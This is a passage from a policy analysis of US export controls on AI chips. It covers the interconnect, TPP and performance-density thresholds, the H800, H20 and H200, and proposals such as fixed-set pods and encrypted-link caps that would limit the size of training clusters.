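DeepSeek-V3 needed a lot of communication between chips to run as well as to train, although a limit on links is meant to leave chips useful for running models. The smallest group of chips that DeepSeek used to generate answers had 320 GPUs in 40 servers, with one expert on each GPU, so every token required traffic between servers. A design that allows very little data out of an eight-chip pod would have ruled out this arrangement.

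Zhao and colleagues calculate the theoretical maximum speed of such a system. Over 400 Gb/s InfiniBand, the exchanges with the experts limit each user to about 67 tokens per second. On Nvidia's GB200 system, which joins 72 GPUs with NVLink at 900 GB/s in one direction, the limit would be about 1,200 tokens per second. The GB200 limit is higher because the links are faster and more chips can communicate at full speed.

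### How much the reduction mattered

DeepSeek-V3 can be read as proof that the reduction barely mattered. DeepSeek's own tests placed the model close to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two of the leading models of 2024. Its engineers hid nearly all the communication between experts behind computation, and NVLink had spare capacity while they communicated. BIS concluded in October 2023 that chips like these offered "nearly comparable" capability for training AI models, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

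But to get this result, DeepSeek had to fit the model's design to its network, write its own pipeline schedule and communication software, and do without tensor parallelism. A less skilled team running standard software on H800s might well have had the 10 to 30% slowdown that Rao expected. DeepSeek also benefited from using a mixture-of-experts model, because it could spread the experts over the chips. Developers of a dense model, in which every token uses all the parameters, can't do this and are more likely to need tensor parallelism.

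The second reading is the better one, though the burden was probably smaller than the list of adaptations suggests. Much of the work dealt with the network between servers, which BIS had not limited, and would have helped on H100s too. Most of the engineering also had to be done only once. DeepSeek has published its communication software, DeepEP, for anyone to use, so the next team does not need to be as skilled. Neither reading supports the idea that slower NVLink capped the size of the cluster.

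### What a fair comparison would need

A GPU-hour total for H800s cannot answer the question without a matching total for H100s. The rate of 43.7% of peak cannot answer it either, because it overstates how fully the chips were used. Zhao and colleagues calculated it against the 16-bit peak, but the chips did much of the work with 8-bit numbers, for which the peak is twice as high.

A clean test would change only the chip and keep the model, the data, the number of chips and the network between servers the same. DeepSeek ran one experiment of this type, but it compared two network layouts rather than two kinds of chip. DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V3 on 2,048 GPUs with each layout and processed 272.80 billion tokens per day with one and 272.52 billion with the other, a difference that its engineers attributed to normal fluctuation.

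An experimenter would have to do two runs on H100s. The first, with DeepSeek's software unchanged, would show how much time the slower NVLink added for that program. The second, with software tuned for H100s, which might use tensor parallelism or set aside fewer multiprocessors for communication, would show what DeepSeek lost by not having the better chip. The experimenter should repeat both runs with a dense model, and count the cost of the engineers' time as well as the GPU-hours. A laboratory that owns H100s could do most of this without buying H800s, by restricting NVLink traffic on its own machines.

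## The October 2023 rule and the end of the interconnect criterion

On 17 October 2023, seven months after Nvidia confirmed the H800, BIS announced a new version of entry 3A090 that dropped link speed as a criterion. It did so without waiting for a controlled comparison of the H800 and the H100. The only remaining criteria were how much arithmetic a chip could do and how much silicon it needed to do it. BIS published the rule on 25 October, and it took effect on 17 November.

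In a summary of the rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) attributed the removal of the interconnect bandwidth criterion to public comments, recent technological developments and an analysis of how the first rule had affected national security. In the rule itself, BIS added that it had spent the year studying the 2022 controls, using open-source reporting, the comments and intelligence, and had learned that some chips outside the controls could provide "nearly comparable AI model training capability". BIS did not name the chips in that passage, but CSET connects the finding with the chips that Nvidia and others had legally designed to fall below the thresholds. BIS also gave no measurements with the finding to show how close the chips' training capability was.

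One sentence in the rule contradicts the change. When a commenter asked how to add up a chip's transfer rates, BIS answered that it was retaining the transfer-rate parameter in the revised entry. The revised entry contains no such parameter, and exporters have to follow the entry. The sentence may be left over from an earlier draft.

BIS also extended the licence requirement to many countries besides China, because Chinese companies had reportedly bought restricted chips through foreign subsidiaries and used data centres abroad. It would generally approve applications for most of these countries, unless the buyer was headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo.

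### Total processing performance and performance density

The first measure in the new test, total processing performance (TPP), is a tidier version of the old processing score:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation.

MacTOPS is the number of multiply-accumulate operations the chip can theoretically do per second, in trillions. Each one multiplies two numbers and adds a third. Data sheets conventionally count this as two operations, so the formula has a factor of 2. An A100 can do 156 trillion multiply-accumulates per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of 2 × 156 × 16 = 4,992, the same as its old score.

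The bit length is now that of the longest input to the multiplication. This removes the ambiguity in the 2022 rule over 32-bit totals. As before, exporters use the speed for dense matrices and the number format that gives the highest result, and they add up the performance of all the processing units on the chip.

The second measure is new:

performance density = TPP / applicable die area.

A die is the piece of silicon that holds a chip's circuits. The applicable area, in square millimetres, includes only logic dies with non-planar transistors, the three-dimensional type found in advanced chips. The A100's die measures 826 mm², so its performance density is 4,992 / 826 ≈ 6.0.

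BIS used the two measures to define two tiers. The first, 3A090.a, covers chips with a TPP of at least 4,800, or with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a performance density of at least 5.92. The second, 3A090.b, covers somewhat weaker chips. The table shows how the tiers apply to data-centre chips.

| TPP | Density outside 3A090 | Density in 3A090.b | Density in 3A090.a |
|---|---|---|---|
| under 1,600 | any | none | none |
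| 1,600 to under 2,400 | under 3.2 | 3.2 to under 5.92 | 5.92 or more |
| 2,400 to under 4,800 | under 1.6 | 1.6 to under 5.92 | 5.92 or more |
| 4,800 or more | none | none | any |

The A100 is again just above the line, this time on both measures.

BIS described the chips in 3A090.b as less powerful, but still usable by "a sufficiently well-resourced actor" to train large AI systems. Exporters could send them to China without an individual licence if they notified BIS first and it did not object within 25 days. This licence exception did not cover exports for military use.

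The entry did not cover chips with a TPP below 4,800 that were neither designed nor marketed for data centres. If such a chip's TPP was higher, exporters could use the notification procedure.

### The H800 under the old and new tests

The H800 can do about 988 trillion 16-bit operations per second, or 494 trillion multiply-accumulates. This gives it a TPP of

2 × 494 × 16 = 15,808,

more than three times the threshold. Under the 2022 rule, its slower links had kept it out of the entry despite an equally high score. Under the 2023 rule, the TPP alone put the H800 in 3A090.a. As a data-centre chip in this tier, it could not use the notification procedure, and BIS would presume against granting a licence for China.

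| Chip | TPP | Performance density | 2022 rule | 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | 2,000 | 2.5 | not covered | not covered |
| A800 | 4,992 | 6.0 | not covered | 3A090.a |
| H800 | 15,808 | 19.4 | not covered | 3A090.a |
| RTX 4090 | about 5,280 | 8.7 | not covered | 3A090.a, notification possible |

In 2022 the interconnect criterion had separated the RTX 4090, a gaming card, from data-centre chips with similar processing speed. After dropping the criterion, BIS had to make the distinction by asking what a chip was designed or marketed for, which depends partly on the manufacturer's intentions and is harder to check than interconnect speed.

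### Many small chips instead of one large one

A limit on TPP alone would have been easy to evade. The H100 has a performance density of about 19.4, so a chip made with the same technology needs only about 242 mm² of silicon for a TPP of 4,700. A manufacturer could sell such chips freely under a limit of 4,800, and four of them together would have more processing power than one H100.

BIS gave this as its reason for adding performance density, and the law firm Baker McKenzie also describes the new parameters as a way to counter workarounds. Shrinking a chip reduces its TPP and area in proportion, so its density stays the same. The small chip in the example still has a density of 19.4, so it falls under 3A090.a. To fall outside the entry at that density, it would need a TPP below 1,600, which means a die of about 82 mm². A buyer would need ten chips of that size to match one H100, and each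 would need its own package, memory and connections.

A manufacturer can also use more silicon for the same processing power. To sell a data-centre chip with a TPP of 4,700 outside the entry, it would have to get the density below 1.6, which takes more than 2,900 mm² of silicon. The largest die that current manufacturing equipment can make in one piece is about 860 mm², so the chip would need at least four dies. The performance density threshold therefore makes avoiding the controls expensive but not impossible, and it doesn't limit how many chips a buyer can connect.

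Both routes also make the links between chips more important, because someone who replaces one powerful chip with ten weak ones has to send data between them that would otherwise have stayed inside one chip. BIS stopped limiting link speed in the same rule that pushed manufacturers towards weaker chips in larger numbers.

### Whether link speed was the wrong thing to measure

The case for dropping the criterion is good. Nvidia had avoided it within months without giving up processing speed. The criterion had a modest effect on training by the estimates available in 2023, and DeepSeek's later results suggest that skilled engineers could reduce that effect further. Limiting each chip's links also does not cap the number of chips in a cluster, as the ring calculation in the first section showed. A limit on TPP is harder to work around because developers need the processing power, and if a manufacturer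 halves it, they need twice as many chips.

BIS also wanted to make the calculation easier, since commenters had complained that the 2022 rule was hard to apply. It rewrote the entry with its technical advisory committee, and without the link condition, exporters no longer had to add up every port on a chip.

But all this evidence concerns one threshold, 600 GB/s, and the chips that Nvidia built to stay below it. BIS could have chosen a threshold of 100 GB/s, which would still not have covered the RTX 4090. One 400 Gb/s network card uses 50 GB/s in each direction, or 100 GB/s by BIS's counting method, and its traffic leaves the chip over PCI Express, which counts towards the total. A chip just below this threshold could barely run one such card at full speed and would have no bandwidth left for NVLink.

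This would have severely restricted tensor parallelism. In the earlier example of eight chips sharing a layer of width 8,192, the H800's links made the whole step 26% longer than on an H100. With links running at 80% of 50 GB/s, sending the partial results would take 2.87 microseconds per token, and the step would take 2.7 times as long as on an H100.

Gradient synchronisation would have been affected much less, because even at 50 GB/s in one direction it adds little to a long training step. Developers could therefore have trained without tensor parallelism, as DeepSeek did, although traffic between experts would have been harder to handle. A much lower threshold would have made training considerably more expensive, but it would not have set a maximum cluster size either. It would also have made the chips worse at running models too large for one chip.

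BIS made a bigger mistake in how it combined its conditions than in the threshold it chose. The 2022 rule restricted a chip only if it had both high processing power and fast links, so slow links exempted even the most powerful chip. BIS could have restricted the most powerful chips regardless of link speed and used link speed only to decide about weaker ones. Such a rule would have covered the H800 because of its processing power, and could have covered a weaker chip with very fast links.

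BIS's finding justified ending the exemption for powerful chips with slow links, but it did not show that link speed is useless as a measure. BIS also remained interested in clusters, and used the same rule to ask for technical solutions that would limit them. Link speed could have been used to identify Nvidia's next chip for China.

### The H20

Nvidia designed the H20 around the 2023 thresholds. With a die the size of the H100's, 814 mm², a chip can have a TPP of just under 2,400 and stay outside 3A090. At 2,400 or above, its density would have to be below 1.6, but a die that size already has a density of 2.9 at 2,400. The H20's commonly reported speed of 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second gives it a TPP of 2,368, about 1% below the threshold, and a density of 2.9, below the limit of 3.2 that applies in that range.

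The table compares it with its two predecessors, using the same reported specifications for the H20.

| | H100 | H800 | H20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPP | 15,824 | 15,808 | 2,368 |
| Performance density | 19.4 | 19.4 | 2.9 |
| Memory bandwidth | 3,350 GB/s | probably 3,350 GB/s | 4,000 GB/s |
| NVLink speed | 900 GB/s | 400 GB/s | 900 GB/s |
| Operations per byte exchanged | 1,100 | 2,470 | 164 |

Nvidia had made the H800 by slowing the H100's links and keeping its processing speed. For the H20, it instead cut the processing speed by 85% and kept the links at their full rate. It also increased the memory bandwidth, which BIS did not limit in 3A090.

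The H20's fast links would have been legal under the 2022 rule too, because its processing score was far below 4,800. Nvidia had no reason to sell such a chip in China while it could offer the much stronger H800.

Chip for chip, the H20 is poor for training. A cluster with the same peak processing speed as DeepSeek's 2,048 H800s would need about 13,700 H20s, along with far more servers, network cards and electricity. But the links between H20s would seldom slow them down. In the tensor-parallel example, an H20 working at half its peak speed computes for 8.2 microseconds per token and needs 0.32 microseconds to send its results. Sending adds 4% to the computing time, compared with 26% on an H100 and 59% on an H800. DeepSeek's two-layer network design, which connects up to 16,384 chips, could accommodate the whole cluster.

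Verdict (2025), drawing on Bloomberg's reporting, describes the H20 as weaker than Nvidia's flagship chips for training but suitable for inference, the use of a trained model to produce answers. It suits inference because it reads its memory faster than the H100 does. To generate one token for a single user, a chip has to read all the parameters of a dense model from memory. If these take up 70 GB, the H20 needs about 17.5 milliseconds and the H100 about 20.9. When a chip serves many users at once, it does more arithmetic each time it reads the parameters, and the H100's higher processing speed gives it the advantage.

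Customers in China bought the H20 in large numbers. Nvidia (2025) reported $4.6 billion in H20 sales for the quarter ending 27 April 2025, even though a new licence requirement interrupted exports to China during that quarter.

### Bandwidth returns in April 2025

On 9 April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to send the H20 to China and other countries under a US arms embargo, or to companies headquartered there. According to Nvidia's securities filing, the requirement also covered any other circuit that achieved the H20's "memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth, or combination thereof".

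The government used the same method as in August 2022, when it took the A100 as its benchmark. But the 2022 letter defined the covered chips by processing performance and link speed together, while the 2025 requirement defined them by memory and links and did not mention processing performance. On a literal reading, fast links alone could bring a chip under the 2025 requirement, however low its processing performance.

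One problem with this reading is that it would cover the chips inside network switches, as any test of links alone does. The wording also doesn't define "combination". A chip with 90% of the H20's memory bandwidth and 90% of its link speed might or might not match it, depending on how one combines the two. A published rule would need a number for each measure and a formula for combining them, and Nvidia's filing includes neither.

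The government told Nvidia that it was concerned these chips might be used in supercomputers or diverted to them. A measure of the links between chips suits that concern better than a measure of one chip's processing speed. At the commonly reported speed of 44 trillion 32-bit operations per second, about 4,500 H20s in a small enough space would reach the 200 petaflops in BIS's definition of a supercomputer. Memory bandwidth relates less directly to the concern, but it accounts for much of the H20's value in running models.

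The measure also restricted AMD's MI308 and equivalent chips, according to Fortune (2025). Nvidia first expected a charge of $5.5 billion for H20 inventory and purchase commitments, but booked $4.5 billion. In July, three months after invoking supercomputers to justify the restriction, the government signalled that it might allow H20 sales as part of a trade truce with China, Fortune (2025) reported in August.

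### The January 2026 rule

BIS went further on 15 January 2026 and opened a route to China for a much stronger chip, the H200. The conditions are in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Exporters still need a licence, but BIS reviews applications case by case, where it previously presumed against granting them, if the chip meets two limits:

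- a TPP below 21,000;
- a total DRAM bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s.

The second limit covers traffic between the chip and its DRAM, the volatile memory that holds the model while the chip works. BIS had expressly excluded this traffic from its 2022 interconnect criterion. BIS names the H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples of eligible chips. The H200 has the same processing speed as the H100, with a TPP of about 15,800, and a memory bandwidth of 4,800 GB/s. The MI325X has a TPP of about 20,900, just below the first limit, and a memory bandwidth of 6,000 GB/s. Nvidia's newer B200 exceeds both limits, with a TPP of about 36,000 and a memory bandwidth of 8,000 GB/s.

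Neither limit applies to the links between chips. The H200 has an NVLink bandwidth of 900 GB/s, more than twice that of the H800, whose export BIS had blocked in 2023. A chip identical to the H200 except for links five times as fast would be eligible for the same review.

Interconnect bandwidth does appear elsewhere in the rule, as one of the figures the applicant has to declare. The others are the TPP, the total DRAM bandwidth, the amount of memory in the chip's package and the peak power consumption. The applicant also has to explain any changes since the product's launch. The 2022 rule relied on the manufacturer's brochure, but the 2023 rule requires an independent laboratory in the United States to confirm the declared performance, including the link speed, before export. The laboratory may test a representative sample from each batch.

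BIS also improved the definition of interconnect bandwidth, which now explicitly includes connections over a system peripheral bus, such as PCI Express. The definition excludes traffic to other circuits in the same package, so a manufacturer can connect several dies in one package at any speed without increasing the declared bandwidth.

The test may leave a gap because it limits total DRAM bandwidth but not interconnect bandwidth. Memory that a chip reaches remotely over an interconnect counts only towards interconnect bandwidth, if the applicant includes it there. On a plain reading, a manufacturer near the 6,500 GB/s DRAM limit could put additional memory behind a fast link and remain eligible. BIS would see the high interconnect bandwidth in the application and could refuse the licence, but the chip would not fail the test automatically.

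With a definition, a declaration and a laboratory check in place, BIS could introduce a link threshold by adding one number. But the threshold would still limit the links of a single chip, and would have the same weakness as the 2022 rule.

For each product, the rule limits the total processing performance exported to China and Macau to half of what the seller has shipped to customers in the United States. If American customers have received a million H200s, BIS could license up to 500,000 for China. The cap applies to the product's total exports, not to each buyer or site, so one company with licences for a large share of those chips could connect them all in one cluster unless BIS attached a condition to prevent it.

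## The fixed-set proposal for chips that communicate fast only within one group

When the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) dropped link speed as a criterion in October 2023, it also asked the public how a different technical limit on links might keep buyers from using controlled chips "in conjunction with large numbers of other such items" to train large models "with capabilities of concern". BIS could then exempt chips with such a limit from 3A090 and 4A090.

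The 2022 rule had exempted powerful chips that communicated slowly with all other chips. BIS was now considering chips that communicate fast within a group and very slowly with everything outside it. Researchers call this design a fixed set because the manufacturer decides which chips belong to the group before selling it.

### What BIS asked for

BIS gave the example of a product with AI chips, ordinary processors and network cards, which together could form a high-bandwidth group of up to, say, 256 AI chips. The limit would keep it "from communicating outside the product or set beyond 1 GB/s" in at least one direction. Each device might identify itself to the others with a cryptographic signature and hold its private key in a tamper-proof root of trust. BIS asked for proposals that would be hard to circumvent, estimates of their cost and timeline, and comments on how many customers would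 want such products.

The 1 GB/s limit applies to the whole pod, not to each chip, because BIS's sentence limits what the "product or set" may exchange with the outside. Descriptions of the proposal don't always make this clear. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a review of 20 mechanisms, describes it as keeping traffic between chips below 1 GB/s "outside a pre-authorised pod", which could be read as a separate limit for each chip.

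A 1 GB/s allowance is much stricter if it covers the whole pod than if it applies to each chip. A pod of 256 chips, each with a 400 Gb/s network card, could normally send 12,800 GB/s. A per-chip allowance would cut this by a factor of 50, while a whole-pod allowance would cut it by a factor of 12,800 and leave each chip about 4 MB/s.

An allowance of 1 GB/s per pod is still plenty for answering requests. If each of the 256 chips generated 10,000 tokens a second, at four bytes per token, the pod would send out about 10 MB/s, or 1% of its allowance. A later section tests whether 1 GB/s is slow enough to prevent training across pods, which depends on the training method.

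The proposal requires a limit "in at least one" direction, which is probably enough because pods must both send and receive data to synchronise gradients. A limit on sending alone would slow the whole exchange while still letting the owner load models and training data quickly. A limit on receiving alone would also slow synchronisation, but a model with a terabyte of parameters would then take about 17 minutes to load.

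### How a fixed set would work

Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at RAND, a US research organisation, developed the idea in a working paper of January 2024. Kulp is also a co-author of the later account by O'Gara and colleagues, which describes the design in outline. Combined with the signatures in BIS's example, it works roughly as follows:

1. The manufacturer assembles the chips into a pod.
2. It authorises each chip to connect at high speed only with the other chips in that pod. It could do this by storing a list of the members' public keys in every chip.
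3. When the pod starts up, the chips check one another. One chip sends another a random number, and the second signs it with the private key in its root of trust. Because the number is new each time, an impostor cannot reuse an old signature. The root of trust also checks that the chip's firmware is unaltered.
4. The chips open their fast links only to members that pass. All other traffic falls under the low limit.
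5. The chips keep testing for unauthorised changes, such as new firmware or an additional chip in the pod, and stop working if they find any.

The limit on communication outside the pod has to cover every connection that leaves it. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) explains that AI data centres have one network for training traffic between chips and a separate one for internet and storage traffic. If the limit covered only the training network, the owner could send gradients over the storage network instead.

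Enforcing a limit on the pod's total traffic also requires something that can add up the total. Each chip could instead be limited to its own share of 4 MB/s, but that limit would also apply to a chip that handled requests for the whole pod. Alternatively, all outside traffic could pass through one gateway with its own root of trust. BIS included network cards in its example set, which would suit this arrangement.

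O'Gara and colleagues leave open which component should enforce the limit. Management software can already show an operator how a cluster is wired, and would be the easiest choice for a cooperative owner, but an uncooperative owner might tamper with it with little effort. Individual devices are harder to tamper with but have less information about the cluster. A server's main processor has information about its own connections but may have none about the rest of the cluster, and a network card or switch can detect only the devices directly attached to it.

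### What exists today

Much of the security hardware is already on the market. Nvidia's H100 has identity keys, firmware checks, signed reports and circuits for encrypting PCI Express traffic. Ansari notes that it also counts traffic over NVLink and PCI Express, and that a designer could add a maximum to these counters. But Nvidia built the counters for finding faults, and software can reach them through the firmware, so a limit based on them would be weak against an owner who wants to remove it.

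No chip on sale checks which other chips belong to its pod and slows traffic to the rest in order to enforce a regulatory limit. Chips also lack self-tests that would disable them if the pod were changed, and physical protection against tampering by an owner with time and a laboratory.

O'Gara and colleagues point out that manufacturers may be able to build mechanisms like the fixed set from existing security functions, changing only firmware or drivers. A fixed set made this way could be available fairly soon and might be adequate for customers with little reason to cheat. Strong physical protection, however, has to be built into the hardware. Ansari cites an estimate that on-chip mechanisms in general would take leading chip firms 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take four more years for enough of the new chips to be in use. Chips sold in the meantime would remain unrestricted.

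### Choosing the size of the pod

A pod must be large enough to run big models but too small to train the models that worry the regulator. Existing products vary widely in size. Nvidia has long sold servers with eight GPUs. Its newer rack joins 72 Blackwell chips through nine NVLink switches, and Google connects up to 9,216 of its Ironwood TPUs, announced in 2025, in one pod. BIS did not explain the figure of 256, but Nvidia had announced in 2022 that an extended NVLink network could join up to 256 H100s.

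The table shows how long one pod would need for two amounts of training. One is the amount used for DeepSeek-V3, which came close to the leading models of 2024. It took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations (six per active parameter per token, with 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens). The other is 10²⁵ operations, above which the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. The chips are assumed to run at 40% of their 16-bit peak.

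| Pod | DeepSeek-V3 | 10²⁵ operations |
|---|---|---|
| 8 H100s | 33 years | 100 years |
| 72 B200s | 19 months | 5 years |
| 256 A100s | 3.3 years | 10 years |
| 256 H100s | 1 year | 3 years |
| 256 B200s | 5 months | 16 months |
| 9,216 Ironwood TPUs | 4 days | 2 weeks |

Eight H100s are too few to train a model like DeepSeek-V3, or even to run it. Its parameters take up about 671 GB at 8 bits each, more than the 640 GB of memory on eight H100s. A rack of 72 B200s has about 13 TB, enough for much larger models. Scher and Thiergart suggest pods of, for example, 128 chips for efficient inference. DeepSeek used at least 320 GPUs to generate answers, more than BIS's example allows, although it could presumably rearrange the model to run on a smaller group of newer chips.

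Allowing a full TPU pod as a fixed set would make the limit almost pointless, so Google would have to sell its chips in smaller sets. This seems possible because Google builds its pods from blocks of 64 chips, but it would lose much of the advantage of its design.

A limit set at a fixed number of chips becomes looser with every generation, as the three rows with 256 chips show. It would take 256 A100s, released in 2020, ten years to perform 10²⁵ operations, but the same number of B200s, released in 2024, would take only 16 months.

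BIS could correct this by limiting the pod's combined total processing performance (TPP). A pod of 256 H100s has a TPP of about 4.05 million. The same total would allow 112 B200s, which have about as much memory (roughly 20 TB), so the smaller pod could still run models of the same size.

Even a limit on TPP would become less effective as training methods improve, because a pod that was harmless when sold can train increasingly capable models with the same amount of computing. A regulator can set a smaller size for new pods but cannot shrink those already sold. This is one reason for the interest in caps that an authorised body can change after sale.

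Nobody seems to have worked out how large a pod should be or how much outside bandwidth it should have. O'Gara and colleagues list both among their open questions. Ansari found no quantitative analysis of which bandwidth limit would prevent frontier training (training the most capable models) without affecting other large-scale computing.

### The case for fixed sets

Unlike either of BIS's actual rules, a fixed set limits both the size of the pod and the speed of its connections to everything else.

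It also restricts customers with modest needs very little. A hospital, university or start-up could still use the most powerful chips at full speed to run models, adapt existing ones or train small ones. BIS expected the approach to allow training "at a small or medium scale". But these customers could not combine pods for one large training run. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* mentions that Meta trained its Llama 3 model with 405 billion parameters on 16,000 H100s. That many chips would fill more than 62 pods of 256, so a run that takes two months on the full cluster would take over ten years in a single pod.

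A fixed set also protects the owner's privacy. The regulator decides the size of the pod before sale and does not need to see any code, data or model afterwards, whereas some other proposals require the owner to report how much computing a training run used or to prove which data went into it. The regulator also does not have to watch the pods continuously, as long as the limit holds.

But the regulator still needs a way to check whether it holds. O'Gara and colleagues treat verifying remotely that a pod is intact as an unsolved problem. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, suggested that manufacturers start with tamper-evident chips, on which any interference leaves permanent traces (CNAS 2024). Inspectors would then need to examine the hardware only occasionally, which is much less intrusive than continuous monitoring but requires owners to let them in.

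### Broken chips and other users

Chips in large clusters fail regularly. If 5% fail in a year, a pod of 256 loses about 13. O'Gara and colleagues consider replacing failed chips a particular problem for fixed sets, because the design is meant to stop the owner from adding chips.

The manufacturer could include spare chips from the start, but they would make the pod bigger unless it kept them switched off until another chip failed. Alternatively, the owner could return the whole pod for repair. rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* implies a price of about $25,000 per chip, so the owner would be sending away $6.4 million of hardware because of one defect.

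A third possibility is for the manufacturer to sign an updated list of members. It would then have to make sure that the old chip is out of use, because an owner could otherwise report working chips as broken, keep them and receive more. The manufacturer could require the owner to return the broken chip, or the other members could permanently reject its key. Rejecting the key keeps the pod at its original size, although the owner might still use the discarded chip elsewhere. Either way, the set is no longer quite fixed, and anyone who stole the manufacturer's signing key could enlarge it.

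If the self-tests are too sensitive, a faulty cable or a botched firmware update could shut down a pod whose owner has done nothing wrong, but tests that are too lenient may miss a real change. A hospital that relies on such a pod would want to know how quickly the manufacturer could restore it.

Fixed sets would also restrict people who do not train large AI models. Scientists use the same chips for climate models and molecular simulations, some of which constantly exchange data across thousands of chips. The limit on outside traffic would affect these scientists as much as AI developers, because it applies to the number of bytes sent, whether those bytes encode gradients or air pressures.

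O'Gara and colleagues argue that rules for AI chips can have little effect outside AI, because high-end AI chips made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced as of 2023. Such rules would spare nearly all electronics, but they would still affect scientists who use high-end AI chips. Under the BIS proposal, these scientists could still apply for a licence to buy unrestricted chips, because fixed sets were proposed as an exemption and not as a requirement for every chip. The harm would be much greater if a government made fixed sets compulsory.

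### Tampering and relaying data

Any limit built into a chip is vulnerable because the owner has the chip in hand. An owner might attack the root of trust, alter the firmware or try to pass off an extra chip as a member of the pod. Ansari warns that secure hardware is hard to build, citing Intel's SGX, a protected area in ordinary processors that researchers broke repeatedly. A manufacturer can fix some errors with new firmware, but not those in the silicon.

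An owner might also send data through other components without modifying the AI chips. O'Gara and colleagues mention the server's main processor as a possible route. They expect this to slow training, and suggest that designers could discourage it by adding delay to the connection. BIS's example addresses the problem more directly by including the processors and network cards in the restricted set. This makes the set more secure but requires several manufacturers' devices to support the same scheme.

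Another weakness of fixed sets, as O'Gara and colleagues explain, is that a few compromised devices could pass data between otherwise intact pods. If each chip had its own licence instead, an owner would have to defeat the protection on every chip. Few devices are needed between pods because each pod can combine its own gradients first and send out only the result. Breaking one device might be expensive, but the cost per chip in the cluster could still be low.

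The risk of tampering depends on the buyer. A company that wants warranty service and future deliveries has a lot to lose by tampering, and may not employ anyone who could do it. A government can pay for a specialised laboratory and may not care about the warranty. Ansari therefore distinguishes between commercial, non-state and state adversaries, and argues that governance hardware should aim to reveal tampering instead of making it impossible. Ansari's model is the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. Revealing tampering is a sensible aim under a treaty with inspections, but it would do little for chips exported to a country that doesn't admit inspectors.

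Training methods that need less communication could weaken the limit without any tampering. These methods are a problem for every proposal of this kind, and a later section examines them.

### How feasible experts consider it

Ansari rates chip-level limits on networking "speculative", the lowest of four grades, used for concepts without a clear path to implementation. Ansari gives limits on cluster size in the surrounding infrastructure a higher grade, "near-term", meaning they need engineering but no fundamental research.

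The low rating seems somewhat harsh for a basic fixed set. BIS outlined a possible implementation in 2023, and Ansari rates several of its components higher. For example, Ansari rates signed reports from chips as near-term if they build on existing commercial security, but as needing research if they must withstand a state. By the same reasoning, a fixed set for ordinary commercial buyers would be a development project, while one that must withstand a state that has the hardware would deserve the low rating.

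O'Gara and colleagues do not rate the proposal overall, but they consider robust protection against tampering essential and call for more research on it. Their paper came out of an August 2024 workshop with specialists in hardware security, machine learning and policy.

Ansari quotes Sastry and colleagues, who describe hardware-based remote enforcement as "highly speculative" and "unproven". Such enforcement lets an authority restrict or disable a chip from a distance after sale. A fixed set doesn't need remote commands, so this judgement applies to it only in part, mainly where both depend on hardware that resists tampering by its owner.

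### Fixed sets as a condition of export

Manufacturers have little reason to develop a restricted product unless they benefit. In December 2024, CNAS (2024) recommended that the Commerce Department define hardware security and governance features and promise that new export restrictions would not apply to chips that had them. Manufacturers could then invest in these features with less risk of losing the market later.

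rebuilding.tech published a more detailed proposal in 2025 by Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a think tank. It concerned an exception that let each company in many countries import up to 1,700 H100s a year, or chips with the same total processing performance, without a licence. Burga wanted to lower this to 200 for countries with a higher risk of smuggling, but keep the limit of 1,700 for chips that BIS had certified as highly secure.

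Fixed sets are one feature that could earn the certificate, but they aren't required. Under the draft text, a manufacturer could qualify with chips that reveal whether someone has moved them to a prohibited country, or with chips that are much less useful for certain purposes, especially training models with military uses. Either way, the protection must resist or reveal tampering. Many manufacturers would presumably choose location checks, which Burga thinks are possible with functions that advanced chips already have.

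The incentive would still be considerable for fixed sets. A buyer limited to 200 H100s could not import even one pod of the size in BIS's example, but could import six a year if the chips were certified.

The draft also requires that circumvention be costly, for example by making the cost grow with the number of chips that someone unlocks. Fixed sets might have trouble meeting this requirement if one compromised device can connect a whole pod to others. The cost would then grow with the number of pods, so an owner of 1,536 certified chips might have to break only six devices.

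Burga would not offer the exemption to China or Russia, because a determined state might defeat any of these mechanisms. Given the limits of current hardware security, this is more suitable than BIS's original idea, which could have exempted some of the most powerful chips from the controls on China. But excluding these countries means that fixed sets would mostly limit buyers who are less likely to attempt a giant training run.

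The exception that Burga wanted to amend was part of a broader January 2025 rule, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said in May 2025 it would rescind. When BIS created a way to export the H200 to China in January 2026, it did not require the chips to come in fixed sets.

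## Adjustable caps enforced by encrypted links

O'Gara and colleagues describe an adjustable cap on the number of linked chips or on the total bandwidth between them. An authorised body can lower the cap after the chips are sold, or raise it for an owner who has a good reason for one larger training run, neither of which is possible with a fixed set of chips.

### How keys can limit a cluster

As in a fixed set, each chip has its own cryptographic identity. Before two chips exchange data, each confirms the other's identity and checks that the cap allows the connection. The chips also check the cap periodically, and if the authority has lowered it, they restrict or close their links.

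The chips encrypt everything they send one another. If they only checked identities, an owner could let two authorised chips identify each other and then insert a device in the cable that copies their traffic to a third. A chip without the right key can't use the encrypted data, so whoever controls the supply of keys controls which chips can join the cluster. A chip that lacks the hardware for encryption could instead challenge its partners to prove their identity at random moments, but O'Gara and colleagues expect that to be less secure. An owner might have a genuine chip answer the challenges and a different chip exchange data between challenges.

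Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, introduce a broader system that could do this. It adds two parts to an AI chip: a guarantee processor, which monitors the chip and checks that it follows agreed rules, and a secure enclosure, which protects both against tampering. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, the second part of the same series, explains how such chips would form a cluster:

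1. The operator declares which chips will send data to which others.
2. Each guarantee processor reads this plan and lists the chips that its own chip has to send to.
3. It asks an outside authority for permission. The authority returns a signed approval and the recipients' public keys, and can add a limit on time or bandwidth.
4. The guarantee processor generates a random session key for its chip's outgoing traffic.
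5. It encrypts a copy of the session key with each approved recipient's public key and sends it to that recipient.
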